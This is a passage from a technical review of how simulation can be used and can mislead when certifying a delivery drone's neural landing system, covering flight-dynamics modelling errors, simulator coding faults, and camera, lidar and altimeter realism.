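A variant runs two systems side by side and rewards the search when only one of them fails. From 2,700 starting positions, the team found 28 flights with a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and 39 the other way round. After retraining the landing network, the maker of the delivery drone could use the same method to look for gardens where the new network fails and the old one does not. That would take far less computing than another 90 million runs, but finding no such gardens would not prove that the new network is as safe as the old one.

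### Tools that generate drone scenarios

Several recent tools generate test scenarios for drones automatically. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) describes what is probably the best evaluated of them. The tool tests PX4-Avoidance, an obstacle avoidance system, by placing two boxes near the drone's planned route and searching for layouts that bring the drone within 1.5 m of a box. A small network, trained on 2,716 simulated flights, uses the size and position of the boxes to predict how close the drone will come to them. To save computing time, the tool simulates only the layouts that the network predicts will be dangerous.

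Of 900 simulated layouts, 375 (42 per cent) brought the drone within 1.5 m of an obstacle, compared with about 10 per cent for the random generator that had produced the training flights. The 900 do not include the flights used to train the small network, so the tool saves simulations overall only if engineers reuse that network often enough. Under the scoring rules of an annual drone-testing competition, the tool ranked first for 2024 and 2025 and second for 2026. Its boxes varied more than those of any rival in 2026, but the resulting flight paths were among the least varied, so many of the 375 hits may be the same weakness found repeatedly.

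Other tools use large language models to write the scenarios. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a loop in which a developer describes a test in ordinary language, such as tracking a missing person through a windy, forested canyon. A language model turns the description into a scenario, runs it in a simulator, analyses the flight data and suggests follow-up tests. The design is at an early stage, and its evaluation has yet to show whether the loop finds faults that engineers would miss. Interviews with practitioners suggested that automation could save 50 to 80 per cent of the effort. Because a language model may invent an explanation for a failure, the authors advise developers to check each explanation against the recorded flight.

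*UAVBench* (2025) is a set of flight scenarios written by language models in a fixed format, with rules that keep them physically realistic and exclude trivially short flights. Because such rules can't establish how often a scenario happens, a manufacturer can use the scenarios to find failures but not to calculate a failure rate.

### How a campaign can mislead

If the maker assumes that someone steps under the drone in one delivery in 10,000, but the true figure is one in 1,000, the estimated injury rate will be about ten times too low, however many simulations the maker runs. The ACAS X team had a milder version of this problem. They had not modelled approaches to parallel runways when they optimised the table, and in simulations of those approaches ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, over a third more.

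Assumptions about people are especially risky. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling him to climb. The designers of TCAS had not allowed for this. Lee and colleagues assumed that every pilot obeys fully after a fixed delay, so their searches could not have found a repeat of Überlingen. People's behaviour may also change once the service starts. Children who learn that the drone brings parcels may run towards it, and the maker would then have to update the distribution.

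A poor pass criterion can miss harm even when the scenarios are right. In the tests by Shrinah and colleagues, 73 of the 900 flights did not finish within 500 seconds, and the hit rate does not count them as dangerous. For a delivery drone, hovering until the battery runs low would be a serious failure. The criterion suggested above, a soft touchdown at least 3 m from anyone, would also miss a toddler walking up to the rotors before they have stopped if the run ends at touchdown.

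Some failures exist only in the simulator. Zhang, Shivalingaiah and Agrawal (2023), in *DroneReqValidator*, found simulated drones flying below the ground because two sources of elevation data disagreed. Anyone looking at the flight would recognise the error and discard the run, but discarding such failures biases the estimated failure rate. Engineers examine the few runs that failed and remove those they can blame on the simulator. They have no reason to examine the millions that passed, even though some may have passed only because of a simulator error, so every correction lowers the estimate. To reduce this bias, the maker could set the rules for discarding runs in advance and repeat a random sample of the simulated landings that passed with the real drone, using dummies where the scenario contains people.

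## Errors in simulated airframe, rotor and motor dynamics

A simulator can get a landing wrong even without simulating cameras or weather, because it has to calculate how the motors move the drone. Most of the error comes from the forces and torques that engineers put into the equations of motion, and some comes from coding mistakes.

### The equations for a quadrotor

Suppose the delivery drone is a quadrotor, which has four upward-facing rotors, two turning clockwise and two anticlockwise. The equations of motion then become

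m · dv/dt = m · g + R · (T + D)

J · dω/dt = τ_thrust + τ_air + τ_reaction + τ_gyro − ω × (J · ω)

T is the combined thrust of the rotors, which points along the drone's vertical axis, and D is the drag. R converts both from the drone's axes to the ground's, so a tilted drone accelerates sideways. The torque τ_thrust tilts the drone when the rotors on one side push harder than those on the other. The torque τ_air comes from air resistance on each spinning rotor, which twists the frame in the direction opposite to the rotor's spin. To turn left or right, the drone speeds up the two rotors that spin one way and slows the other two.

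τ_reaction is an extra twist that lasts only while a rotor's speed is changing, and τ_gyro is the gyroscopic torque of the spinning rotors when the drone rotates. Designers of flight controllers usually neglect these two, according to *A Comparative Study of Nonlinear MPC and Differential-Flatness-Based Control* (2021), and many simulators omit them as well.

A simulation can contain substantial errors even in the aircraft's mass and rotational inertia. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compares 50 simulated and 50 real flights of a drone that changes shape to pass through a 20 cm gap. Just after the gap, the simulation underestimated the drone's maximum tilt by 42 per cent and its maximum rate of rotation by 15 per cent. The real drone was 20 per cent heavier than the simulated one, its inertia differed by 10 to 18 per cent depending on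 the axis, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. Correcting the mass, inertia and motor response cut the error to 4 per cent for tilt and 6 per cent for rate of rotation.

Small additions can change a drone's inertia a great deal. Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, measured a palm-sized, 40 g research drone. Propeller guards add only 4 g but raise its inertia about the roll axis by more than 80 per cent, because they sit far from the centre. When the team fed recorded motor commands into their simulator, it matched the real drone for about 200 milliseconds and then drifted away. Errors in the position of the centre of gravity had a particularly large effect. A parcel changes the mass, the inertia and the centre of gravity together, so the maker of the delivery drone has to simulate a range of parcels, including badly packed ones.

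### Motors, batteries and delay

The simplest simulators assume that a rotor produces the commanded thrust at once. A common improvement is

dΩ/dt = (Ω_command − Ω) / T_m

where Ω is the rotor's speed and T_m its time constant, the time it takes to complete 63 per cent of a change. Gräfe and colleagues measured 50 milliseconds. *E2E-Fly* (2026) lists 35 milliseconds for a more powerful quadrotor, and *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives about 150 for very small drones. The constant clearly has to be measured for each design.

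A single constant may not be enough to model how a rotor changes speed, because standard motor controllers drive the rotor to speed it up but typically rely on air resistance to slow it down. *Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of that name that uses a separate constant for each.

Rotor speed then has to be turned into thrust. The textbook formula, as Moore, Tokumaru and colleagues (2025), in *ROSflight 2.0*, give it, is

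f = C · ρ · D⁴ · Ω² / (4π²)

Here ρ is the density of the air, D is the diameter of the propeller and C is a coefficient assumed to be constant. Engineers usually clamp the drone to a force sensor and fit a curve to the measured thrust. The curve holds for a stationary drone, but a rotor's thrust changes when the drone moves through the air. The curve also depends on the air density on the day of the measurement. If the air is 10 per cent less dense, the same rotor speed gives 10 per cent less thrust.

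Battery voltage limits how fast the motors can turn. It falls gradually during a flight and dips further whenever the motors draw a lot of power. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, found that the steady rotor speed of a Crazyflie Brushless is proportional to the voltage to the power of 0.8 when the motor command stays the same. A 10 per cent drop in voltage therefore reduces rotor speed by about 8 per cent and thrust by about 15 per cent. *L1Quad* (2023) uses a simpler rule, in which thrust is proportional to the square of the voltage. Under that rule, thrust falls by 42 per cent as a battery cell runs down from 4.2 to 3.2 volts.

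Many flight controllers compensate for falling battery voltage by raising the motor command, which works until the command reaches its maximum. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues modelled the battery, this compensation and the command limit, then flew the real drone around a circle 50 times at different speeds. At the highest speed, 4.08 m/s, the simulation underestimated how far the drone strayed from the circle. A replay of one controller's flights showed that the real motors reached their limits more often than the simulated ones. The team lists several possible causes but has not settled on one. Incorrect inertia values may also have contributed, because the team flew the drone without propeller guards but their table uses the values that Gräfe and colleagues give for the drone with guards.

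The delivery drone's battery matters most at the end of a long trip, when the drone has to land with little thrust in reserve. A simulation campaign that starts every landing with a full battery would miss the failures caused by this lack of thrust.

Delays between computers are hard to simulate because they vary. Moore and colleagues sent commands from an onboard computer to the flight controller and back 400 times a second for 45 seconds. With one set of hardware, the round trip averaged 1.7 milliseconds but took as long as 84. With a more tightly integrated set, it averaged 0.4 milliseconds and never exceeded 2.3. Many simulators use a fixed delay, which may be close to the average but omits the rare long delays.

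### The air around the rotors

Crazyflow calculates drag as proportional to speed, which is adequate for slow flight. At higher speeds, the drag on a drone's body grows roughly with the square of the speed, and the delivery drone can reach 25 m/s. Leaving drag out can make a controller look better than it is. In *Gradient-Enhanced Partitioned Gaussian Processes for Real-Time Quadrotor Dynamics Modeling* (2026), a controller flew smoothly between waypoints in a simplified simulation but lost height and overshot in a more detailed one. Neither result was checked against a real flight, so the experiment shows only how much the choice of model can affect the simulated result.

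Blade flapping occurs when a drone moves forward, because each blade meets faster air on one side of its circle than on the other. *On the Trajectory Dependence of Atmospheric Boundary Layer Turbulence Sensing* (2018) explains that the blade produces more thrust and bends more on the side where it advances, which tilts the thrust slightly. Much of the theory comes from helicopters, whose blades have hinges and adjustable pitch. Most quadrotors have fixed-pitch blades, and *Aerodynamics of Rotor Blades for Quadrotors* (2016) notes that many of the quantities in the helicopter theory cannot be measured on them.

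Ground effect matters most for landing. Near the ground, air pushed down by the rotors cannot escape freely, and the pressure adds lift. *Hoverflie* (2026) cites experiments in which helicopter formulas underestimated this effect for quadrotors, which gained extra thrust at heights of up to five rotor radii. If the delivery drone's rotors have a radius of 35 cm, the effect could begin about 1.75 m above the lawn.

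Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters*, measured the effect with a quadrotor fixed above a movable board and in real flights. They model the extra thrust as a fraction of the normal thrust:

extra thrust / normal thrust = a / (h² + b)

where h is the height of the rotors and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. Near the board, the thrust at a given rotor speed changed by around 30 per cent. A tilted drone also experienced a torque that pushed it back towards level, because its lower rotors gained more lift than its higher ones. This torque was strongest about 18 cm above the ground and became weaker below that. When the team included it in the controller's model, the position error in a fast flight at that height fell from 12.7 to 7.0 cm.

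The standard formula predicted that rotor drag would be 5 per cent lower at a height of 10 cm than at 2 m, but the measured drag was about 40 per cent lower. Yang and colleagues could not explain this, and recommend measuring the drag at each height instead. Gardens complicate landing further, because a drone may descend with two rotors over a low wall and two over grass. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra thrust on one side pushed a drone away from an obstacle it was passing over.

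### Four simulators and one real drone

Schuck and colleagues tested how much such approximations matter by comparing Crazyflow with three other simulators: gym_pybullet_drones, Learning to Fly and CrazySim, which is built for software-in-the-loop testing. The real aircraft was a Crazyflie 2.1, which has weaker motors than the Brushless model.

It flew a horizontal circle and a vertical figure-eight, each at two speeds and five times. The team set the mass and inertia in every simulator to those of the real drone and ran each simulator once per real flight, from the same starting state and with the same type of controller. They measured the gap as the root-mean-square distance between the simulated and real positions:

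gap = √(average of |p_sim(t) − p_real(t)|²)

Squaring the distances gives large deviations more weight. These are the average gaps in millimetres:

| Path (time per lap) | Crazyflow | gym_pybullet_drones | Learning to Fly | CrazySim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow circle (9 s) | 18 | 47 | 88 | 104 |
| Fast circle (3.5 s) | 60 | 122 | 226 | not completed |
| Slow figure-eight (10 s) | 11 | 19 | 25 | 67 |
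| Fast figure-eight (5.5 s) | 21 | 40 | 53 | 102 |

CrazySim crashed in all ten attempts at the fast circle. It had the largest gap on the other paths, even though it was the only one of the four simulators that ran the real flight software. Crazyflow had the smallest gap on every path, and the differences were too consistent to be chance.

However, the authors were testing their own simulator, Crazyflow, and chose the paths themselves. They had measured the Crazyflie's motors, thrust and drag extensively for Crazyflow, while the other simulators mostly used older values. In their favour, they published their code and data, and Gräfe and colleagues had separately found that gym_pybullet_drones deviated significantly from a real Crazyflie 2.1.

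The position gaps also understate the errors in the simulated forces, because the controller keeps steering the simulated and real drones back to the same path. If the simulated thrust is 5 per cent too low, the controller commands slightly more and the position hardly changes. Tolerating this error is reasonable for the delivery drone as long as its motors have power to spare. Once they reach their limits, the controller can no longer compensate, and the two drones' paths may diverge quickly.

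### Which errors mattered

To find out why CrazySim did so badly, the team made four corrections to it and then removed them one at a time, a method called ablation. They synchronised its clocks, added the reaction torque, replaced its simple motor model with their own and corrected the sign of the gyroscopic torque, which CrazySim had reversed. The gaps are again in millimetres:

| Version of CrazySim | Slow circle | Fast circle | Slow figure-eight | Fast figure-eight |
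|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four corrections | 16 | 125 | 9 | 22 |
| Clocks not synchronised | 34 | 251 | 23 | 38 |
| No reaction torque | failed | failed | 9 | 22 |
| Simple motor model | 15 | 125 | 9 | 22 |
| Gyroscopic torque reversed | 16 | 126 | 9 | 22 |

The clock error roughly doubled the gap. CrazySim runs the flight software on one clock and the physics on another. On the team's computer, the physics ran at 0.99 times real time with CrazySim's default physics engine, Gazebo, and at 0.91 times with an alternative, MuJoCo. At 0.91, the simulated drone moves for only 0.91 seconds for every second the flight software counts. If the drone is turning at 100 degrees per second, the software calculates from the gyroscope that it has turned 100 degrees in that second, but it has turned only 91. The error depends on the computer's speed, so the same test could give a different result on a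 busier machine. Crazyflow avoids the problem by advancing the controller and the physics together, step by step.

In CrazySim, the drone could not complete enough runs of either circle without the reaction torque, although its figure-eights hardly changed. By Newton's third law, a motor that speeds up its rotor in one direction twists the frame in the other, with a torque of J_rotor · dΩ/dt. This torque acts as soon as the rotor begins to accelerate, whereas the torque from air resistance builds up only as the rotor gains speed. A simulator with slow motors and no reaction torque therefore turns the drone too late, and the controller overcorrects.

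The team found the same problem in two simulators that take commands for individual rotors. On the fast circle, the simulated drone crashed after 2.2 seconds in Flightmare and after 13.8 seconds in Learning to Fly, but the real drone flew all four laps. Flightmare's designers built it for racing drones, whose motors respond so quickly that the reaction torque hardly matters. The drone flew longer in Learning to Fly because that simulator assumes faster motors than the team had measured. A test of three laps, or 10.5 seconds, would not have revealed the instability in Learning to Fly.

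The simulator gym_pybullet_drones omits both the reaction torque and the motor lag, and its drag values come from an older study. Yet when the team substituted their own drag measurements and changed nothing else, its gap on the fast circle fell to 41 mm, compared with 60 mm for Crazyflow. It also did better than Crazyflow on the slow circle, about equally well on the slow figure-eight and worse on the fast figure-eight. Omitting both the lag and the reaction torque probably does less harm than omitting only the reaction torque, because rotors that respond instantly never turn the drone late. Adding one realistic effect to a simulator can therefore make it less accurate.

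A list of the effects a simulator includes therefore gives an authority only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Measurements on the aircraft being certified are stronger evidence, and so is a test of whether the result changes when each effect is removed.

### Coding faults

The reversed gyroscopic torque was one of three coding faults that Schuck and colleagues found in CrazySim. The other two were in its default, Gazebo-based version. A typo made the flapping term ten times larger for one propeller than for the other three, which twisted the drone to one side. The code also contained hard-coded thrust constants for a different Crazyflie model with stronger motors.

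Reversing the sign of the gyroscopic torques made almost no difference because two rotors spin each way, so their torques nearly cancel. If a motor failed, they would no longer cancel, and a wrong sign could affect the result. A manufacturer using the simulation to show that its drone comes down safely on three rotors would therefore be relying on code that ordinary flights barely test.

The team says the flapping term and the thrust constants both made the default version worse, but it did not correct them separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Switching to MuJoCo, which has neither fault, reduced the gap on the slow figure-eight from 67 to 22 mm, but the MuJoCo version also used some of the team's own drone measurements.

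These are failures of verification, and simple checks could have caught some of them. For example, a left turn and a right turn should be mirror images, but they will not be if one propeller flaps ten times too much. This check would miss the gyroscopic fault, because the sign is reversed in both turns. An engineer could find that fault by calculating the torque for one spinning rotor by hand and comparing it with the program's output.

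### Larger drones and aircraft with wings

Schuck and colleagues also tested a commercial drone, the Holybro X500, which weighs 2.2 kg and measures 50 cm between opposite motors. They used a simpler model that treats the drone as a point with drag and describes how quickly its tilt and total thrust follow commands, without modeling each rotor. They fitted it to less than four minutes of flight data. The gap was 59 mm on the slow circle and 160 mm on the fast one. The same kind of model gave gaps of 14 and 19 mm for the smaller Crazyflie 2.1, so the gap on the fast circle was about eight times as large for the X500.

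The difference is smaller relative to size, since the gap was about a third of the X500's width and a fifth of the Crazyflie's. If it stayed at a third for the delivery drone, the simulated position would be off by more than 60 cm, enough for the simulation to miss a collision with a parked car. But the gap may not grow in proportion to size. A fitted model of this kind also can't show what happens when one motor fails, because it doesn't represent the motors separately.

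*AgiPIX* (Kuruppu Arachchige, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an inspection drone of about the same width at up to 6 m/s. The drone strayed from a figure-eight by 6 cm in simulation and 14 cm in real flight, and from a spiral by 4 cm in simulation and 10 cm in real flight. Both used the same control software, so the simulation made the drone look two to three times as precise as it was. Errors that make a drone look more precise than it is are more dangerous than simulated crashes like those in CrazySim, because a crash prompts someone to look for the cause.

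Wings add modelling problems that quadrotors mostly avoid. A wing's lift grows steadily as its nose rises relative to the oncoming air, until the airflow separates from the upper surface and the wing stalls. Beyond that point, lift depends on the wing's recent motion as well as its current angle, and one wing may stall before the other and roll the aircraft. Small changes in the wing's surface can change the angle at which it stalls. Some delivery drones have both wings and rotors, and they pass through this stall region each time they slow down to hover. Large wings also bend and twist, so the simulator needs a model of the structure coupled to a model of the airflow instead of a rigid-body model, and engineers have to validate both. Bending changes the lift, which bends the wing further, and at high speed the two can reinforce each other until the structure breaks, which is called flutter.

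Small indoor drones are useful for studying simulators because they are cheap enough to crash and cameras around the room can track them with high accuracy. Researchers can therefore repeat a flight and isolate one cause of error at a time. Some errors, such as an unsynchronised clock or a reversed sign, could occur in a simulator for an aircraft of any size. But the numerical results do not apply to larger aircraft, because air flows differently around a rotor a few centimetres long than around a large one, and heavier rotors take longer to change speed. Indoor flights also have no gusts, so wind needs separate treatment.

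The delivery drone's maker needs to support a claim about one landing in 30 million, and five flights per path are also far too few for that. Schuck and colleagues measured the gap only during the second of three laps, to reduce the influence of starting and stopping, so their comparison includes no landings.

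## Errors in simulated cameras and other sensors

Even if a simulator reproduced the delivery drone's motion exactly, it would still have to calculate what the drone's sensors read. These readings matter most for the network that picks the landing spot, because its only information about the garden is an array of pixel values.

### From the garden to the network's input

A renderer starts with geometry, the shape and position of everything in view. Surveys can supply the large shapes. In *OrthoTrack*, Dhaouadi, Bauer and colleagues (2026) rendered drone video from a three-dimensional model of Berlin with a median vertical error of 18 cm. Such a model contains the houses that stood at the time of the survey, but not a washing line put up since.

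Each surface in the simulated scene needs a material, which is a formula for how much light it reflects in each direction. Dry paving scatters light fairly evenly, while wet paving partly mirrors the sky, so they need different formulas. The renderer also has to trace light from the sun and sky, including light that reaches a lawn after bouncing off a white wall. Fast renderers only approximate these reflections, so their shadows may be too dark or too even.

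A real camera's lens bends straight lines and scatters bright light into flare. Its sensor cannot record both a sunlit patio and the shade under a hedge in full detail, so depending on the exposure setting, the patio turns plain white or the shade turns plain black. When a drone descends from sunlight into shadow, the camera may need several frames to readjust, whereas a simulated one often has perfect exposure throughout.

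Renderers normally calculate the scene at a single instant, but a real exposure lasts perhaps a hundredth of a second. A drone that rotates at 50 degrees per second turns half a degree in that time. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, this smears each point over about 8 pixels. *GaussGym* (2025) describes a way to imitate motion blur with little computation, by rendering a few frames along the camera's path and blending them. Many cameras also compress the image before passing it on, which removes fine texture and can leave faint square blocks. These effects are missing when a simulator sends uncompressed images to the network.

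### Why a network reacts to differences that people ignore

A network can respond to flaws that a person would hardly notice in a rendered lawn, such as missing sensor noise or edges that are slightly too sharp. Training adjusts the network's parameters to use any pattern in the pixel values that improves its score.

Small differences in pixel values can also add up. Suppose one step of a network multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results. If every pixel changes by one brightness level, up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel and the sum moves by about 1. The sum moves by 1,000 if each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight. Rendering errors fall between these extremes because they follow the same pattern across the whole image.

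Researchers have studied this sensitivity with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the right wing supplies the images. The network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the line and its heading error θ, and a simple controller turns them into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024) gives the formula for one version:

steering angle = −0.74 · p − 0.44 · θ

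Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Much of the research uses images from the flight simulator X-Plane. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) explains that this avoids the high cost of operating a real aircraft.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reports 400 simulated runs of a similar controller under four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds, the aircraft averaged 29 cm from the line and was never more than 1.02 m away. The paper adds that real taxiways also have skid marks, puddles and spots of paint. In the *SAVER* test, the aircraft started 5 m from the line, the largest starting offset in those 400 runs, and the researchers added random noise to every pixel. After taxiing 100 m, the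 aircraft could not get within 1 m of the line with 90 per cent reliability. Noise like this would hardly stop a person from following a painted line. The comparison between the two tests is rough because they may have used different networks.

### Comparing errors instead of appearances

If networks and people respond to different things, photorealism is a poor measure of whether images are fit for testing. *NeuralSRender* (2026) used a video-generating model to make scenes from a driving simulator look more lifelike, then trained networks on the results and tested them on real images. The full method raised the score for detecting objects from 35.1 to 40.6. A variant that gave the video model only the depth of each scene lowered the detection score from 35.1 to 30.9 but raised the score for labelling every pixel from 32.4 to 37.4.

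How much a detector's performance drops on simulated images depends on the network as much as on the task. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors, all trained on real photographs, on real and rendered versions of the same street scenes. One detector's score more than halved on the rendered images, while another's fell far less. They found that two measures of image similarity, FID and LPIPS, were good indicators of this gap. Such measures can help a maker choose between renderers, but they don't predict how many errors a particular network will make.

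Adding rendered images to the training data raised the weakest detector's score on rendered images by 74 per cent and slightly lowered its score on real ones. This brings the simulated test closer to the real one but also adapts the network to the renderer.

Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, proposed using a perception algorithm as the judge of simulated images. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, turned this into a simple measure for matched pairs. It pairs each object in a real photograph with the same object in a rendered copy of the scene, and averages the difference in the network's performance over all the pairs:

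IPD = average of |overlap in the real image − overlap in the rendered image|

Overlap measures how closely the box a network draws around an object matches the correct box, from 0 for a miss to 1 for a perfect match. Chen and Negrut compared overlap on real and rendered images of rocks in imitation lunar terrain, using two formulas for how the surfaces reflect light. For a detector trained on real photographs, the difference in overlap between real and rendered images was 0.23 with a general-purpose formula and 0.32 with the Hapke formula, which planetary scientists developed for surfaces like the Moon's, so the more specialised formula gave less useful images. For detectors trained on either rendered set, the differences between the two rendered sets were only 0.05 and 0.03, so comparing only the renderers would not have revealed the gap between real and rendered images.

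Comparing results for each real scene and its rendered copy also shows more than comparing error totals. Suppose the landing network misjudges 20 of 1,000 real gardens and 20 of their rendered copies. If they are the same 20 gardens, the renderer reproduces whatever causes the errors, but if none of them match, the equal totals are a coincidence.

Errors can also grow after perception. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a driving network labelled two sets of rendered views about equally well but planned noticeably worse on one of them. The maker should therefore compare the chosen landing spots as well as the labels.

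Papers often give weaker arguments for the realism of their simulators. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) reports a great similarity, judged by eye, between a real runway image and generated ones. In *Sensor-driven control of UAS using AI in simulation*, Pywell, Beh and colleagues (2025) added a camera feed from a game engine to a drone simulator that had none. They describe the feed as good enough for networks trained on real images, but give no comparison with real footage.

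### Synthetic runways and real ones

Runway detection is the best-documented case in aviation. *LARD* (2023) is a public dataset of runway images, mostly generated from Google Earth, with a much smaller set of frames from real landing videos labelled by hand. For its successor, *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered approaches to 260 airports with five programs, three based on satellite images and two flight simulators. The same coordinates did not always mark the same place in each program. An error of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label useless, so the team measured the corners separately for every program. About 110,000 images passed the quality checks.

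The team then trained networks on one source, four sources or all five, and tested them on airports not in the training data. Training on all five gave the best average performance. A network trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on every other source. A manufacturer using X-Plane for both training and testing would have missed this weakness. But the tests used only synthetic images in good weather, so they do not show how the networks would perform on real runways.

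Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, did test on real images, 200 by day and 200 by night, from eight airports that the networks had not encountered in training. They had 1,000 real daytime images for training and generated 10,000 more in X-Plane, half of them at night. The scores are average precision, for which 100 is perfect:

| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
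|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Synthetic night images nearly tripled the score on real night images, but that score was still far below the daytime one. The good daytime result for X-Plane images is compatible with *LARD 2.0*, which tested its X-Plane network on images from other renderers, not on photographs. The networks had already learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs, which the team suggests is one reason the synthetic images worked so well.

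These results support using synthetic images for training, but the aviation company Xwing used only real images for its final test. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how the company trained its runway detector on 23,442 real and 5,000 synthetic images and reserved 3,488 real images from nine flights for certification. Xwing still needed simulation to estimate the failure rate, because its limit was one failure in 10,000 approaches. By the rule of three, even 3,488 independent images without a failure would show only that the detector fails on at most one image in about 1,160, and images from the same flight are far from independent. Durand, Dubois and Moss therefore want flight tests to validate the simulator.

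### Scenes built from photographs

Gaussian splatting avoids much of the work of modelling a scene by hand. Software fits many soft-edged coloured blobs to photographs of a real place until images rendered from the blobs match the photographs. It can then render the place from new positions nearby. Schuck and colleagues filmed their flight space with a phone for ten minutes, built the splat in under four minutes and spent about 14 minutes training a network to navigate in it.

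In *Habitat-GS* (2026), people ranked images rendered from Gaussian splats above conventional renders in 62 per cent of comparisons, and the splat images were also closer to real photographs on a computed measure. Neither result shows that a network would make the same errors on splat images as on photographs.

In *FalconWing*, Miao, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a network entirely in a Gaussian-splat reconstruction of an indoor arena, then had it attempt ten real landings with a 150 g model aeroplane. They replayed each attempt in simulation from the same estimated starting position. All ten simulated landings succeeded, compared with eight of the real ones. In both failures, the aeroplane started with its nose steeply down and the video flickered, a fault that strong vibration or changing light can cause in its analogue camera. Ten flights are too few to measure the gap between simulated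 and real performance, since eight successes are compatible with a true success rate from 44 to 97 per cent.

The paper gives the average distance from the centre line as 37 cm in simulation and 41 cm in reality. The 41 cm figure appears to come from dividing the total for eight landings by ten. Dividing by eight gives 51 cm, compared with 39 cm for the same eight runs in simulation.

An ordinary Gaussian splat also preserves the lighting in the original photographs. *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) describes a version in which the direction, strength and colour of the light can vary during training. Moving people are harder to reproduce. The related method that Lindström and colleagues tested treats every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than pedestrians. They excluded night scenes and heavy rain because no such method for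 driving could yet reproduce lens flare or water spray.

### Inertial sensors, lidar and altimeters

Gyroscopes and accelerometers return only three numbers per reading, but simulators can still misrepresent their errors. Simulators often add random noise of a fixed size to the true values. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that real noise varies with temperature and motion, and that successive errors are related. If 100 gyroscope readings have independent errors of 0.1 degrees per second, their average is off by only about 0.01. If all 100 share the same error because the sensor has warmed up, the average is still off by 0.1. At that rate, the calculated tilt is wrong by 6 degrees after a minute unless another sensor corrects it.

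Vibration can produce errors that look like real movement. A rotor that turns 100 times a second shakes the accelerometer at the same rate. If the flight computer took 99 readings a second, the readings would rise and fall once a second, as if the whole drone were bobbing. Filters and faster sampling normally prevent this, but engineers cannot find out that they chose the wrong filter by testing in a simulator that leaves out vibration.

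Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. The usual simulation follows a thin ray from the sensor to the first surface it meets. A real beam has some width, so at the edge of a garden table, part of the beam may hit the table and the rest may hit the ground, and the sensor may report a distance in between. A pond or a black car may reflect too little light for any reading. Laser altimeters have the same problems. A simple ray model also leaves out dust, which Amazon found could interfere with the MK30's altitude sensors. Barometric altimeters infer height from air pressure, which falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 m of climb near the ground. If the weather lowers the pressure by 1 hectopascal during a flight, the altimeter reads about 8 m too high.

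### A terrain model in software, on hardware and in the field

Altitude above sea level helps an aircraft avoid the ground only if the flight software also has the ground's height. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025) tests a terrain model for small drones. The model combines American elevation data, with points 1 to 10 m apart, with satellite images. The elevation data describe bare ground, without trees or buildings.

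The main task was to calculate the coordinates of a person or fixed point shown in a camera image. The software draws a line from the camera through that point and finds where it meets the terrain. In a noise-free software test, the result matched the correct coordinates to more than ten decimal places. This confirmed the geometry but did not test the accuracy of the sensors.

The team next connected the real onboard computer to a simulated drone. One drone had to find a person and send the position to another, and the system passed this test repeatedly. At a farm in Michigan, message delays differed from those in the simulation, the system lost some messages, and the team had to change the code.

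Altitude errors caused more trouble. The terrain model put the farm's ground at 274 to 275 m above sea level. A drone on the ground there reported 280 m in one test, and 270 and then 272 m in another test the same day. The calculated positions of fixed points were off by 1.5 m on average and 4.2 m at most, but some positions of detected people were off by more than 10 m. In one set of tests with poor satellite positioning, a drone flew so far to the left of its intended path that it almost hit trees.

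The team has not yet tested flight at a constant height over hills, but the effect of such altitude errors can be calculated. To fly 20 m above ground at an elevation of 275 m, the software targets an altitude reading of 295 m. If the reading is 5 m too high, the drone is 15 m above the ground and could hit a 16 m tree missing from the elevation data. Resetting the altitude before take-off would remove a constant error, but not the 2 m change within a single test. The delivery drone therefore cannot rely on a terrain model for the last few metres of its descent. The study used two drones of one model and no mountainous sites, so errors elsewhere may be larger or smaller.

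### Which landing-site errors need real images

In *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection*, Banerjee and Faieghi (2026) built something similar to the delivery drone's landing-spot network. They took a network trained on real street photographs and trained it further on rendered city scenes to label each pixel of an aerial image as road, walkway, tree and so on. A conventional program then adds a margin around obstacles and picks the centre of the largest clear circle.

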